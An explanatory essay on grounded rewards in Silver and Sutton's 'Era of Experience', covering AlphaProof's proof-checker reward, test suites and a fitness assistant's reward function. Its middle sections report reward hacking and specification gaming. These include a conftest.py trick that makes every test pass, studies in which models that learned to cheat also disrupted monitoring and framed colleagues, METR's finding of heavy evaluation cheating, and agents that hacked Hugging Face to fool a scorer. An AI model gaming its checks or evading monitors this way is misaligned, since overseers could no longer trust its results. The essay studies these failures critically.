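# Grounded rewards in Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience": how they would work, what alignment critics say, and whether they give an agent anything at stake

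## What Silver and Sutton proposed in 2025

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a numerical score that follows its actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), two leading researchers in the field, proposed that AI agents (programs that act in an environment over time) should acquire most of their further ability this way. The agents would learn from long streams of their own activity, and their rewards would come from measured consequences of their actions, such as a user's heart rate, a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. Silver and Sutton contrasted this with the usual training of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn first from large amounts of human text and then from people's ratings of their answers.

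Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Sutton, his former doctoral supervisor, has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The essay continues a line of thought Sutton has pursued for years. His 2019 "bitter lesson", according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, was that the biggest advances in AI had come from machines with a lot of computing power and little built-in knowledge. In lecture slides, Sutton describes AI's seven decades as a reluctant move toward experience, in which reward was the step that let researchers define goals in terms of experience.

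The essay is an eight-page position piece with no new experiments and no mathematics. On 24 April 2025, Crouse's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* described it as an excerpt from a forthcoming MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*. The book, edited by George Konidaris, was still forthcoming in May 2026, according to John Rust's *The Shape of the Ask* (2026). Critics have responded to the preprint.

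### How an agent learns from reward

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes its environment, picks an action, and receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The textbook chapter *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning* describes the agent's task as working out from this stream what to do to maximise the reward it accumulates. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so a language tutor built this way might try a week of verb drills and then a week of conversation, and use the student's marks to find out which worked better.

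"Accumulates" needs an exact meaning, because a stream may have no end and an endless sum can grow without limit. The usual definition discounts later rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If the tutor takes one step a day and its only reward is an exam mark 180 days away, the mark counts for about 16 per cent of what it would count today when γ is 0.99, and about 84 per cent when γ is 0.999. An agent meant to pursue goals over months therefore needs a γ very close to 1, or the distant exam will count for almost nothing compared with small rewards that come sooner.

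Learning would be far too slow if an agent had to wait half a year for its first feedback, so many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation or plan. These estimates can be wrong, and temporal difference learning, a method Sutton published in 1988, uses later estimates to correct earlier ones. Suppose the tutor predicts a final mark of 60 one Monday and 64 the next, after a good week. The exam is still far off, but the four-mark rise is evidence that the earlier estimate was too low, so the algorithm moves it part of the way up.

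In *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Andrew Barto treat anything that the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors. It also includes the computation of the reward, even when that runs on the same chip as the agent, because the reward defines the task. An agent free to rewrite its reward could give itself any score and would have no task left. This boundary is a convention for describing the system, not a physical barrier, so an agent able to run code on the machine that computes its reward might find a way to change it.

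An agent can fail because its reward is poorly chosen or because it learns the wrong goal from a good reward. In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, an agent scores well on the reward as written but defeats its purpose. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's points as its reward. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin that earned the reward always lay at the far end of the level during training. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ran past it to the far end. The reward was a good one for collecting coins, so measuring more accurately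 who has the coin would not have helped. The essay uses neither term, and its closest remark is about people who game the goals that others set for them.

### Three eras

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into eras by what systems learn from. In the era of simulation, agents learned inside games and other closed systems with a clear reward, usually a win or a score. They matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Atari games and StarCraft II. Agents trained with the same methods turned a Rubik's cube with a robot hand and managed data-centre cooling. These agents could not move on to open-ended problems, which have many possible rewards that all seem ill defined.

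In the era of human data, researchers got round that difficulty by training models on a large part of what people have written. Such a model can write poetry, solve physics problems, diagnose illness and summarise legal documents without anybody defining a reward for each task. Reinforcement learning kept a smaller role as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and the model is trained towards the answers they prefer. Silver and Sutton think the field lost something in this change, because a system that imitates people can't discover knowledge for itself the way AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, did when it found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

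Silver and Sutton give two reasons for expecting the era of human data to end. First, they say developers have used up most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will, and progress from supervised learning on human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they cite no measurement of the slowdown. Second, new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are by definition absent from existing data, so a system that is to find them must at some point try things and see what happens. They expect the data agents generate this way to dwarf human data and to improve as the agents do, since a stronger agent gets itself into more instructive situations. Their main evidence that this change had begun was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned mathematics largely from its own attempts at formal proof.

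The chart accompanying this history shows the share of the field's effort and computation devoted to reinforcement learning. The share is high in the era of simulation, low in the era of human data, and then rises again. Silver and Sutton label the chart a sketch, and it should be treated only as one.

### Four features of the agents

Agents of the new era would differ from chatbots in four ways. First, each agent would keep learning from a single stream of actions and observations that continues for months or years. The essay describes a conversation with a language model as a short episode in which the model aims only at a good answer and after which little or nothing carries over. An experiential health agent could instead follow a user's sleep and diet over many months and adjust its advice to the trend. Such an agent could also accept a step that does no good now, or does some harm,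 for the sake of a later result. The discount factor and the value function become important again here, and Silver and Sutton admit that methods for estimating value from long, unfinished streams need more work.

The agents Silver and Sutton propose would act and observe through more than dialogue. Text to and from a user is a privileged channel that no animal has, since animals communicate with each other through the same senses and muscles they use for everything else. The agents would use screens and menus as people do, and would also run code, read environmental sensors, point a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory.

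The agents would also plan from experience. Language models reason in chains of human-like text, and Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. More seriously, they fear that a system that reasons only as people have will inherit people's mistakes. An agent trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and more reasoning in those terms would not have corrected the error. They propose giving the agent a world model, which learns to predict the consequences of the agent's actions, including rewards. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, a health assistant would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and it would later correct the model using what actually happened.

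The remaining feature is grounded reward, which the rest of the proposal depends on most. An agent can have it without the other three. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that changing the source of reward need not change the source of experience. A model can collect rewards that depend little on human judgement while it trains only on tasks that people picked, in environments that people built beforehand. Such an agent would have grounded rewards but none of the independence that Silver and Sutton expect from the four features together.

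### Judging before and measuring after

Silver and Sutton call a reward human prejudgement when a person rates an action without seeing its consequences. A grounded reward comes from signals in the environment that result from the action.

| Task | Prejudgement | Grounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a user's health | An expert rates the advice | Resting heart rate, sleep duration, activity levels |
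| Teach a language | An expert rates the teaching | Exam results |
| Reduce global warming | An expert rates the proposed experiment | Measured carbon dioxide levels |
| Find a stronger material | An expert rates the proposed experiment | Tensile strength and stiffness from a materials simulator |
| Bake a better cake | An expert rates the recipe | The eater's report on the taste |
| Relieve a headache | An expert rates the treatment | The patient's report of the pain |

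In the last two rows, a human supplies the reward on both sides of the distinction, and the difference is whether the judgment comes before or after the consequence. A cook who reads a recipe and calls it good is prejudging it, while a diner who calls the cake good after eating it is reporting a consequence, so her report counts as grounded. Silver and Sutton add that experience and human data are not exact opposites. They give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, although people are a large part of what it experiences. This partly answers Rust's objection that a child learns what matters in the world from the attention of other people and that more experience alone will not supply this, since the definition allows an agent's experience to include other people. However, the essay does not explain how an agent would learn from them what deserves its attention.

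Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement puts a ceiling on the agent's performance. If a cook reads three cake recipes, he might score them 8, 6 and 3 out of 10, while diners who ate the cakes would score them 6, 7 and 9. An agent that learns from the cook's scores settles on the first recipe. Each time it tries the third, training pushes it away, so more training only makes it more reliable at avoiding the best cake. However much ability or data the agent has, it cannot discover a strategy that its rater undervalues, because it learns only from the rater's opinion.

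Silver and Sutton also observe that RLHF replaced value functions with human experts. The cook's verdict is a forecast of how much the diners will enjoy the cake, so it serves as a value function, but the training procedure treats it as a reward. A learned value function is corrected when the real reward comes in, whereas the cook's forecast is never corrected because nobody in the procedure eats the cake.

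The cake example shows only that an agent cannot get past what its raters can recognise. People can often recognise a good solution that they could not have produced, as a chess coach may see the strength of a move she would never have found. The example therefore does not support Silver and Sutton's stronger claim that, under human-centred training, "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Their argument is strongest where even experts forecast badly, as with a new drug or a year-long course of teaching.

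If an agent cannot find strategies that its rater undervalues, it also cannot find strategies that a measured signal undervalues. A tutor rewarded by exam results, for example, has no reason to discover a way of teaching that makes students fluent in conversation but no better at the written exam. Grounding removes the errors that come from judging too early, but not those that come from what the chosen measurement fails to cover.

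Whether a signal is grounded depends on the goal as well as the timing, so some signals are hard to classify. An examiner uses human judgement to mark a Spanish exam, but the mark is grounded because the student's answers are a consequence of months of teaching. A student's rating at the end of a lesson is less clear. The rating reflects a consequence if the goal was an enjoyable lesson, but if the goal was to learn Spanish, it is a guess about what the lesson will turn out to have taught, which the student is poorly placed to make.

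Grounded rewards can also be slow to arrive, and the carbon dioxide example is an extreme case. A carbon dioxide reading measures a real consequence, but it is nearly useless as feedback on one proposed experiment, because any effect would reach the atmosphere years later, mixed with the whole world's emissions. An expert could give an opinion of the experiment the same afternoon, though that opinion would be ungrounded. Silver and Sutton would presumably have the agent rely on a value function and a world model in the meantime. That is reasonable in principle, but both would have to learn from a signal that the agent's actions hardly ever affect.

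The materials simulator differs from the other entries in the table because it calculates its signals from equations instead of measuring a physical sample. The signals are tensile strength, which is the pull a material withstands before it breaks, and Young's modulus, which measures its stiffness. By counting the simulator as a source of grounded reward, Silver and Sutton let "environment" cover any system, physical or not, that responds to the agent's actions according to its own rules. On that reading, AlphaZero's wins and losses were grounded too, and the new era differs from the era of simulation in the variety of its signals and the open-endedness of its tasks. A weakness of this broad definition is that an agent rewarded by a simulator may find a material that is strong only in the simulator.

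### Many signals, and someone to choose among them

Silver and Sutton think many signals could serve as grounded rewards. Some of those they list are financial (cost, profit, sales, income, stocks, economic indicators). Others measure performance (error rates, accuracy, productivity, efficiency, yields, success, exam results), attention (visits, likes) or physical quantities (power, speed, distance, energy consumption). They also list climate and health metrics, hunger, pleasure and pain. They add that signals could come from particular events or from patterns in the raw stream of observations and actions.

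An agent could in principle take any one of them as its reward. In 2021 Silver and Sutton, with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, hypothesised that "reward is enough", meaning that maximising reward can produce all the abilities that make up intelligence, including perception, language, social intelligence and generalisation. They reasoned that even a simple goal may require a wide variety of skills in a complex environment.

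The hypothesis concerns how capable an agent becomes, not whether it is useful to a particular person. Silver and Sutton concede that pursuing one signal does not at first appear to give people a general assistant that they can reliably steer towards whatever they want done. An agent that maximises sales might become very capable and still be no help to someone who wants to learn Spanish this year and get fit the next. Silver and Sutton instead propose a user-guided reward function, a neural network that selects and weighs environmental signals to suit the user's stated goal and changes with the user's feedback. They expect this feedback to let people correct a misaligned reward step by step before it does great harm, though they do not promise perfect alignment.

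Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have disputed that expectation. The dispute is about which signal is used, who reads it, what the agent can do to it, and how soon anyone would notice. Can people steer such rewards towards what they want?

The presence of hunger on the list also raises the question of whether an agent that learns from consequences has anything at stake, or only registers a number whose meaning someone else has fixed. For a meal-planning assistant, hunger would be a measurement of the user's state. If it stayed high for a month, the user would suffer but the assistant would run as before. On one philosophical account, an outcome matters to a living thing because its own continuation depends on that outcome, and in that sense the user has something at stake.

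## Proof checkers and software tests as sources of reward

AlphaProof, the essay's main evidence for a new era, gets its reward from a proof checker. This program accepts a mathematical proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the checker, without anyone having to read them and decide which ones deserved a reward.

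### From a checked proof to a reward

A formal proof looks more like a computer program than the prose in a mathematics journal. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which the user states a theorem and proves it with commands called tactics. Suppose the theorem is that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". The first tactic assumes "P and Q", leaving "Q and P" as the goal. The second splits that goal into two smaller ones, Q and P, and two more tactics prove these from the matching halves of the assumption. After each tactic, Lean displays what the user may assume and what remains to be proved. A tactic that does not apply produces an error. The tactics also build a complete record of the argument. Lean's kernel, the core program on which everything else relies, checks that record from the axioms to the conclusion.

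*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which Silver co-authored, describes how to turn this process into a reinforcement learning task. The agent observes the current assumptions and goals, its action is a tactic, and every tactic earns a reward of −1. An episode ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. An unbranched proof of 12 tactics therefore earns −12, and a shorter proof earns more. When a tactic splits a goal, only the longest branch counts. If the third tactic makes the split and the two branches need four and seven more, the total is −10, whereas counting both branches would give −14. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule to encourage the agent to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

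Every tactic gets a reward of −1, whether or not it helps. AlphaProof learns which tactics help by training only on proofs that Lean accepts. Its neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more are needed, an estimate called the value function. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, drops those that fail, and searches mostly from the positions that look closest to a proof. It scores a goal that seems to be n tactics from completion as γⁿ⁻¹, where γ is again a discount factor, so a goal one tactic away scores 1 and more distant goals score less. When the search finds a proof, the network trains on it, learning both to suggest its tactics and to predict the remaining length at each point.

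Even here, the designers had to close some loopholes. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that lets a mathematician leave a gap in a proof to fill later. An agent free to use it could finish any theorem in one tactic, so AlphaProof's environment rejects tactics that rely on it. The team had also added some private axioms, for example to set one goal aside while the agent works on another, and a proof that relied on one could establish something false. The system therefore checks every finished proof again in standard Lean and verifies that it depends only on the three axioms commonly accepted there. These precautions worked because the designers could specify exactly what a legitimate proof may contain.

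### Where the hundred million came from

Unlike a Go program, which starts every game from the same empty board, a theorem prover needs a new theorem each time, and people have written few problems in Lean. Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate ordinary mathematical problems into Lean. It turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each. These are statements for AlphaProof to attempt, whereas the essay's figure of a hundred million refers to proofs.

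The training system chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove each statement, so even a bad translation was useful. If the translator dropped a condition and made a true theorem false, AlphaProof could practise disproving it. The system favoured statements that were new or that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and gave more computing time to those AlphaProof kept failing to solve. Lean supplied the reward automatically, but the translation work took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU is Google's specialised AI chip), more than the roughly 80,000 used for the main reinforcement learning.

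AlphaProof also relied on human data. Before any trial and error, its network learned from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 examples of single steps in human-written Lean proofs. Those examples also made up a tenth of the data during reinforcement learning. The essay describes AlphaProof as "initially exposed to around a hundred thousand formal proofs", which leaves out most of what people had contributed.

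### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024 AlphaProof attempted five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, attempted the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved, but it solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions by the official rules.

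Contestants get nine hours in all, while AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its three solutions, which it spent on further learning. For each problem, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trained on them until it could prove the original. Some problems required finding an unknown answer, as in "find all functions such that…". For these, the team had Gemini guess 500 answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones. Gemini's wrong guesses did little harm because a reliable checker verified the proofs. AlphaProof quickly eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong guesses on one problem and 98 per cent on another, though only 7 per cent on the hardest.

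The result is good evidence for one part of the essay's argument, that trial and error can add ability that human examples don't supply. On competition problems kept out of its training, AlphaProof improved throughout reinforcement learning and ended far ahead of the version that had only imitated human proofs. The result is weaker evidence that a new era has begun. Hubert and colleagues compare theorem proving to a single-player game in a perfectly simulated environment, which is close to how Silver and Sutton describe the era of simulation. AlphaProof has a grounded reward but not the months-long stream of experience the essay describes. It works in episodes that end with a proof or a timeout, and each Olympiad run began again from the same general version of the network.

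### Who decides what the theorem says

Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what a mathematician intended. Human experts translated the Olympiad problems by hand, and they failed throughout the first day to translate one of the combinatorics problems. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator successfully translated the three problems that AlphaProof solved. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, a panel of Lean experts judged 60 per cent of its translations correct overall, but only a third of those in combinatorics.

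A wrong translation is harmless practice in training, but it matters a great deal when someone wants to know whether a particular theorem is true. Hubert and colleagues found faulty statements even in miniF2F, a public collection of competition problems that researchers use to compare provers. Some were false as written, and others had contradictory assumptions. Any statement follows from contradictory assumptions, so an agent could "solve" one of these problems by deriving the contradiction, without doing the intended mathematics. Lean would accept the proof, which would be valid. The mistake would be in the statement, and only a person who understood the original problem could find it.

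People also decide which theorems are worth proving. AlphaProof's training system ranked problems by what its designers called interestingness, but this measured how often AlphaProof had recently solved them. Hubert and colleagues leave mathematical taste as an open question, along with how to move from solving set problems to building new theory. AlphaProof's reward is therefore grounded in a limited sense, because checking a proof doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but people still determine what the theorem means and whether it is worth proving.

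### Tests that a program can fool

Few tasks have a checker as strict as Lean. Silver and Sutton's other mathematical example is a DeepSeek model that learned to solve problems written in ordinary language. A common way to score such work is to compare the final answer with a known solution, but a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In programming, the usual checker is a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected output. The essay counts feedback from running code as part of the move towards experience, and a test result fits its definition of a grounded reward.

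Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts lists, and the test suite tries it on three lists. A correct function passes, but so does one that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers. A Lean proof that the function sorts correctly would have to cover every possible list. Tests are also vulnerable because the agent's code often runs on the same machine as they do. Python's most popular testing tool automatically loads a file named conftest.py if it finds one, so an agent that can create this file can change how the tool reports results and make every test pass, whatever the code does. This is specification gaming, and the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes predicted such cheating in his reply to the essay.

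*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examined what can happen when a model learns to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers told a model about some ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through extra training documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to coding. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to misbehave in those other ways.

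Outsiders could not tell how far the finding depended on Anthropic's models and training methods. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They built programming tasks with three known loopholes and gave a reward of 4 for passing the tests and 1 for laying out the reasoning in the right format. In one version, the instructions described the cheats and forbade them. In the other, the researchers first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats, such as news articles and blog posts, and then gave it instructions that did not mention the cheats.

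All four models learned to cheat in the first version under most settings, despite the instruction not to. In the second version, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The team then tested whether the models would misbehave elsewhere, for example by disrupting the systems monitoring them or framing a colleague. The table covers the first-version runs with the most flagrant misbehaviour and all the second-version runs in which a model learned to cheat.

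| Source of knowledge about the cheats | Model | Overall misalignment score | Disrupting monitoring | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Olmo 7B (two runs) | 4.0–4.3% | 1–2% | 18% |
| Instructions | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Instructions | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Training documents | Olmo 7B (two runs) | 10.0–12.8% | 4–10% | 39–65% |
| Training documents | Olmo 32B (two runs) | 5.7–6.3% | 9–15% | 15–25% |

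Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models cheated consistently, but that the cheating did not consistently spread to other misbehaviour. In the second version, most of the rise in misalignment came from a single test about framing a colleague. Cheating may not have caused all of the rise. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, reading the invented documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen in its own model. Olmo 7B drifted slightly towards misbehaviour even in a control run with the loopholes closed, so its high scores are hard to interpret. For Olmo 32B, the increase over the control was clear.

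The team varied a penalty that keeps a model's behaviour close to what it was before reinforcement learning. With the larger penalty, models more often worked towards an honest solution in their written reasoning and then cheated anyway, but they also misbehaved less elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues hypothesise that a model that cheats without reasoning about it has memorised a trick and generalises less from it. If they are right, a developer who raises the penalty could reduce the spread of misbehaviour but also make the original cheating harder to see in the model's reasoning.

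The finding that the models cheated is firmer, and it is evidence against the idea that measuring consequences is enough. The tests measured a real consequence of running the code, but the models learned to pass them without solving the problem.

### Cheating on an evaluation

Cheating also distorts the scores people use to judge a finished model. Unlike a training reward, an evaluation score does not affect what the model learns unless someone later uses it for training. But evaluators and trainers may use the same kind of automatic test, and both then have to decide what counts as a pass.

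METR, a nonprofit research group, met this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, and has nothing to do with how long the model itself runs. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. (OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.)

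METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules or exploits a loophole as a failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that counting those attempts as successes raised the figure to over 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks. Leaving them out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. But it also removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

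The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is identical in both. The figures differ only in which passes count as genuine. METR could look for cheating afterwards and report the uncertainty, but in training an automatic checker gives the reward immediately. An undetected cheat gets the same reward as an honest solution, so the agent has reason to cheat again.

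In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) investigated with two METR researchers, and his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes the agents' days-long effort to make the evaluation's scorer accept cheats. An evaluation like this shows what an agent will do for a score, but does not by itself show which training reward, if any, taught the agent to do it.

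### Environments that return no verdict

Lean and test suites are checkers that people have already built. Tasks in the wider world often have no such checker, but Silver and Sutton still expect "no shortage of grounded signals to provide a basis for reward". Two groups that are also enthusiastic about learning from experience, and have tried it in practice, report that the signals they most need are scarce.

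*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) gives the example of an agent filling in a form on a website. The site may confirm that the form was submitted without showing whether each entry was correct. If the agent typed the wrong date of birth, the error might not surface until weeks later. In other tasks, the agent makes a long series of calls to different programs and the result is late or ambiguous, so it is hard to tell which calls contributed to it.

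This objection does not refute the essay's claim if the claim is read literally. The confirmation page is a signal from the environment, and so are the time the page took to load and the number of clicks. None of them shows whether the agent did what the user wanted. A reward based on the confirmation page would teach the agent to submit forms, whether or not they were correct. Signals that distinguish success from something that looks like it are scarce, and Silver and Sutton's list of quantities that the world "abounds with" does not help an agent find one for a particular task.

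Zhang and colleagues respond by doing without reward for part of the training. They start with recordings of experts doing a task. At each point in a recording, the agent proposes some actions of its own, tries them, and records what happens next. It can then learn from these results in two ways. In implicit world modelling, the agent learns to predict the result of each action, such as the error message that follows an invalid date on a flight-booking site. In self-reflection, the agent compares the result of the expert's action with the results of its own and writes an explanation of why the expert's was better. If a shopper has a budget of $20, and the expert clicked on a blue shirt for $15 while the agent tried a red one for $30, the agent would explain that the red shirt costs too much. It then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

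Both methods, world modelling and self-reflection, beat plain imitation of the experts on all eight benchmarks with each of three small language models. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, world modelling raised the smallest model's success rate from 41.8 to 60.2 per cent. On a travel-planning benchmark, self-reflection raised the largest model's from 17.2 to 32.2 per cent. With either method, an eighth of the expert recordings was enough to beat imitation of the full set in WebShop. Gains were smaller on realistic websites, where every model stayed below 10 per cent. The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so these low scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. In the three environments where a reward was available, reinforcement learning also reached higher scores when it started from a model trained with either method.

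Experience helped here, but expert judgement still decided what the agent should do. Both methods end by training the agent on the expert's actions, and self-reflection assumes that the expert chose better than the agent did, which may not be true. When Zhang and colleagues had the agent try many alternatives at each step, self-reflection helped less, partly because some of the alternatives would also have led to success. An agent that found a better route than the expert's would learn to explain why its own route was worse. This limits the agent in the same way that Silver and Sutton say human prejudgement does. The researchers could train an agent without a measure of success, but they needed benchmarks that had one to show that the training had worked.

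In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) report the same difficulty, which they call "the absence of an automatic oracle", in a tool that suggests code as programmers type. The tool has more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. In place of an oracle, they rely on the user, who has to make the code work and so has a reason to correct a bad suggestion. When the system makes a suggestion, it records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. The code between them at that point becomes the answer the model should have given. A second language model trims it to the length of a single suggestion, a filter removes faulty or unsafe examples, and the first model trains to reproduce the remaining examples.

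Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Among users outside the company it rose from 25.0 to 37.6 per cent, so the model had learned more than the habits of one workforce. Acceptance rates can mislead because a tool can raise its rate by offering only easy suggestions, and Dong and colleagues trained theirs partly on when to make no suggestion. However, the share of all code that came from the tool also rose inside the company, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent, which suggests that the extra acceptances did not come simply from offering less.

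Echo's training uses no reward, and the way it learns from the user is somewhere between prejudgement and consequence. The programmer sees the suggestion in its real setting and may run the code before moving on. But the system counts the code as final when the cursor moves away, whether or not anyone has run it. A programmer in a hurry may leave a quick fix that works at first but causes problems later, and the model will learn that fix. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose an automatic system to judge whether a user's correction meets a high enough standard. Somebody would have to define that standard, and the system would have to apply it before any later problems appeared.

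## A fitness assistant rewarded by heart rate, sleep and steps

No program can check whether a person has become fitter the way Lean checks a proof. A wearable tracker can measure things that tend to change with fitness, such as resting heart rate, but somebody has to choose which measurements to count and how much weight to give each. Silver and Sutton propose making this choice with their user-guided reward function, the neural network that the user's feedback gradually corrects. Their main example is a user who asks an assistant to "improve my fitness". They present this method as a sketch and say that other approaches may also work.

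### From a request to a reward

The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, which here would include the tracker's readings, and outputs a single number, the reward. For the fitness request, Silver and Sutton suggest that the reward might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. If the user had asked for help with Spanish, the same network could have returned exam results instead of using the tracker's readings.

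The assistant then learns by trial and error which suggestions raise the number. It might discover that this user sleeps longer after an evening walk than after a late gym session. Nobody has to rate either suggestion, since the tracker provides a new measurement every morning. The user also occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and a training procedure adjusts the network in response. If the user complains of exhaustion, for example, the network might give more weight to sleep and less to steps. Silver and Sutton hope that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning".

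### Two nested searches

Silver and Sutton describe this as bi-level optimisation, meaning one search inside another. They give no formulas, but a simple version is easy to write down. Suppose the network multiplies each signal by a weight and adds up the results:

R = w₁H + w₂S + w₃K

H is the fall in resting heart rate in beats per minute, S is extra sleep in hours, and K is extra steps in thousands, all compared with the user's usual level. The inner search keeps the weights fixed and looks for the best policy, which is the rule the agent follows in choosing its actions:

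π\*(w) = the policy that maximises E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …] under the weights w

E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ is the discount factor. The outer search looks for the weights that lead to the best feedback, U, from the user:

w\* = the weights that maximise E[U(π\*(w))]

The user rates only the coaching, not the weights behind it, so the outer search can't evaluate new weights until the inner search has adjusted the coaching. If a change of weights takes four weeks to show up in the coaching, trying a higher and a lower value for each of three weights takes 24 weeks. The weather or a new job may also change the user's satisfaction in that time. A network that had already learned from thousands of other users could start with sensible weights, but Silver and Sutton don't say whether users would share a network.

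They also don't specify what counts as feedback, how often the user gives it, or what happens when today's satisfaction conflicts with next year's health. A more serious gap is that U is a fixed standard in the formulas, but in practice the assistant's actions affect what the user sees and believes, and so what the user reports.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that grounded human feedback can also be treated as the agent's single overall reward. The combination of heart rate, sleep and steps then becomes an intrinsic reward, which the agent constructs because it helps to earn good feedback. An agent that learns only from R gains from a user's satisfaction only if it shows up in those signals. If its overall objective is U, it gains from anything that raises the user's reported satisfaction, whether or not the user gets fitter.

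### Why not reward satisfaction directly?

A weekly rating gives an agent very little to learn from, and earlier work on reward design helps explain why a different reward might serve the user better. The footnote cites a 2004 paper on intrinsically motivated learning by Nuttapong Chentanez, Andrew Barto and Satinder Singh. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes the reward function an agent learns from during its lifetime from a fitness function that scores that lifetime as a whole, much as an animal's evolutionary fitness is measured by its reproductive success. The paper calls a reward function optimal for a given agent if it leads to the highest average fitness across the environments the agent might face.

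In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated agent lived for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry, and nothing for drinking. However, it could not eat while thirsty, and after it drank, its thirst had a one in ten chance of returning at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, so the agent had a reason to drink. Agents with this reward gained more fitness than agents whose reward depended only on hunger.

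This supports part of what Silver and Sutton propose. Their user's satisfaction corresponds to fitness, and sleep or heart rate to thirst, which matters because of what it leads to. A second experiment by Singh and colleagues supports a similar point about long-term goals. Food appeared in boxes only in the second half of the agent's life, but the best reward function encouraged the agent to open boxes from the start, so the agent already knew how to open them when the food appeared. Rewarding a regular bedtime long before the user feels any benefit might likewise help a fitness assistant.

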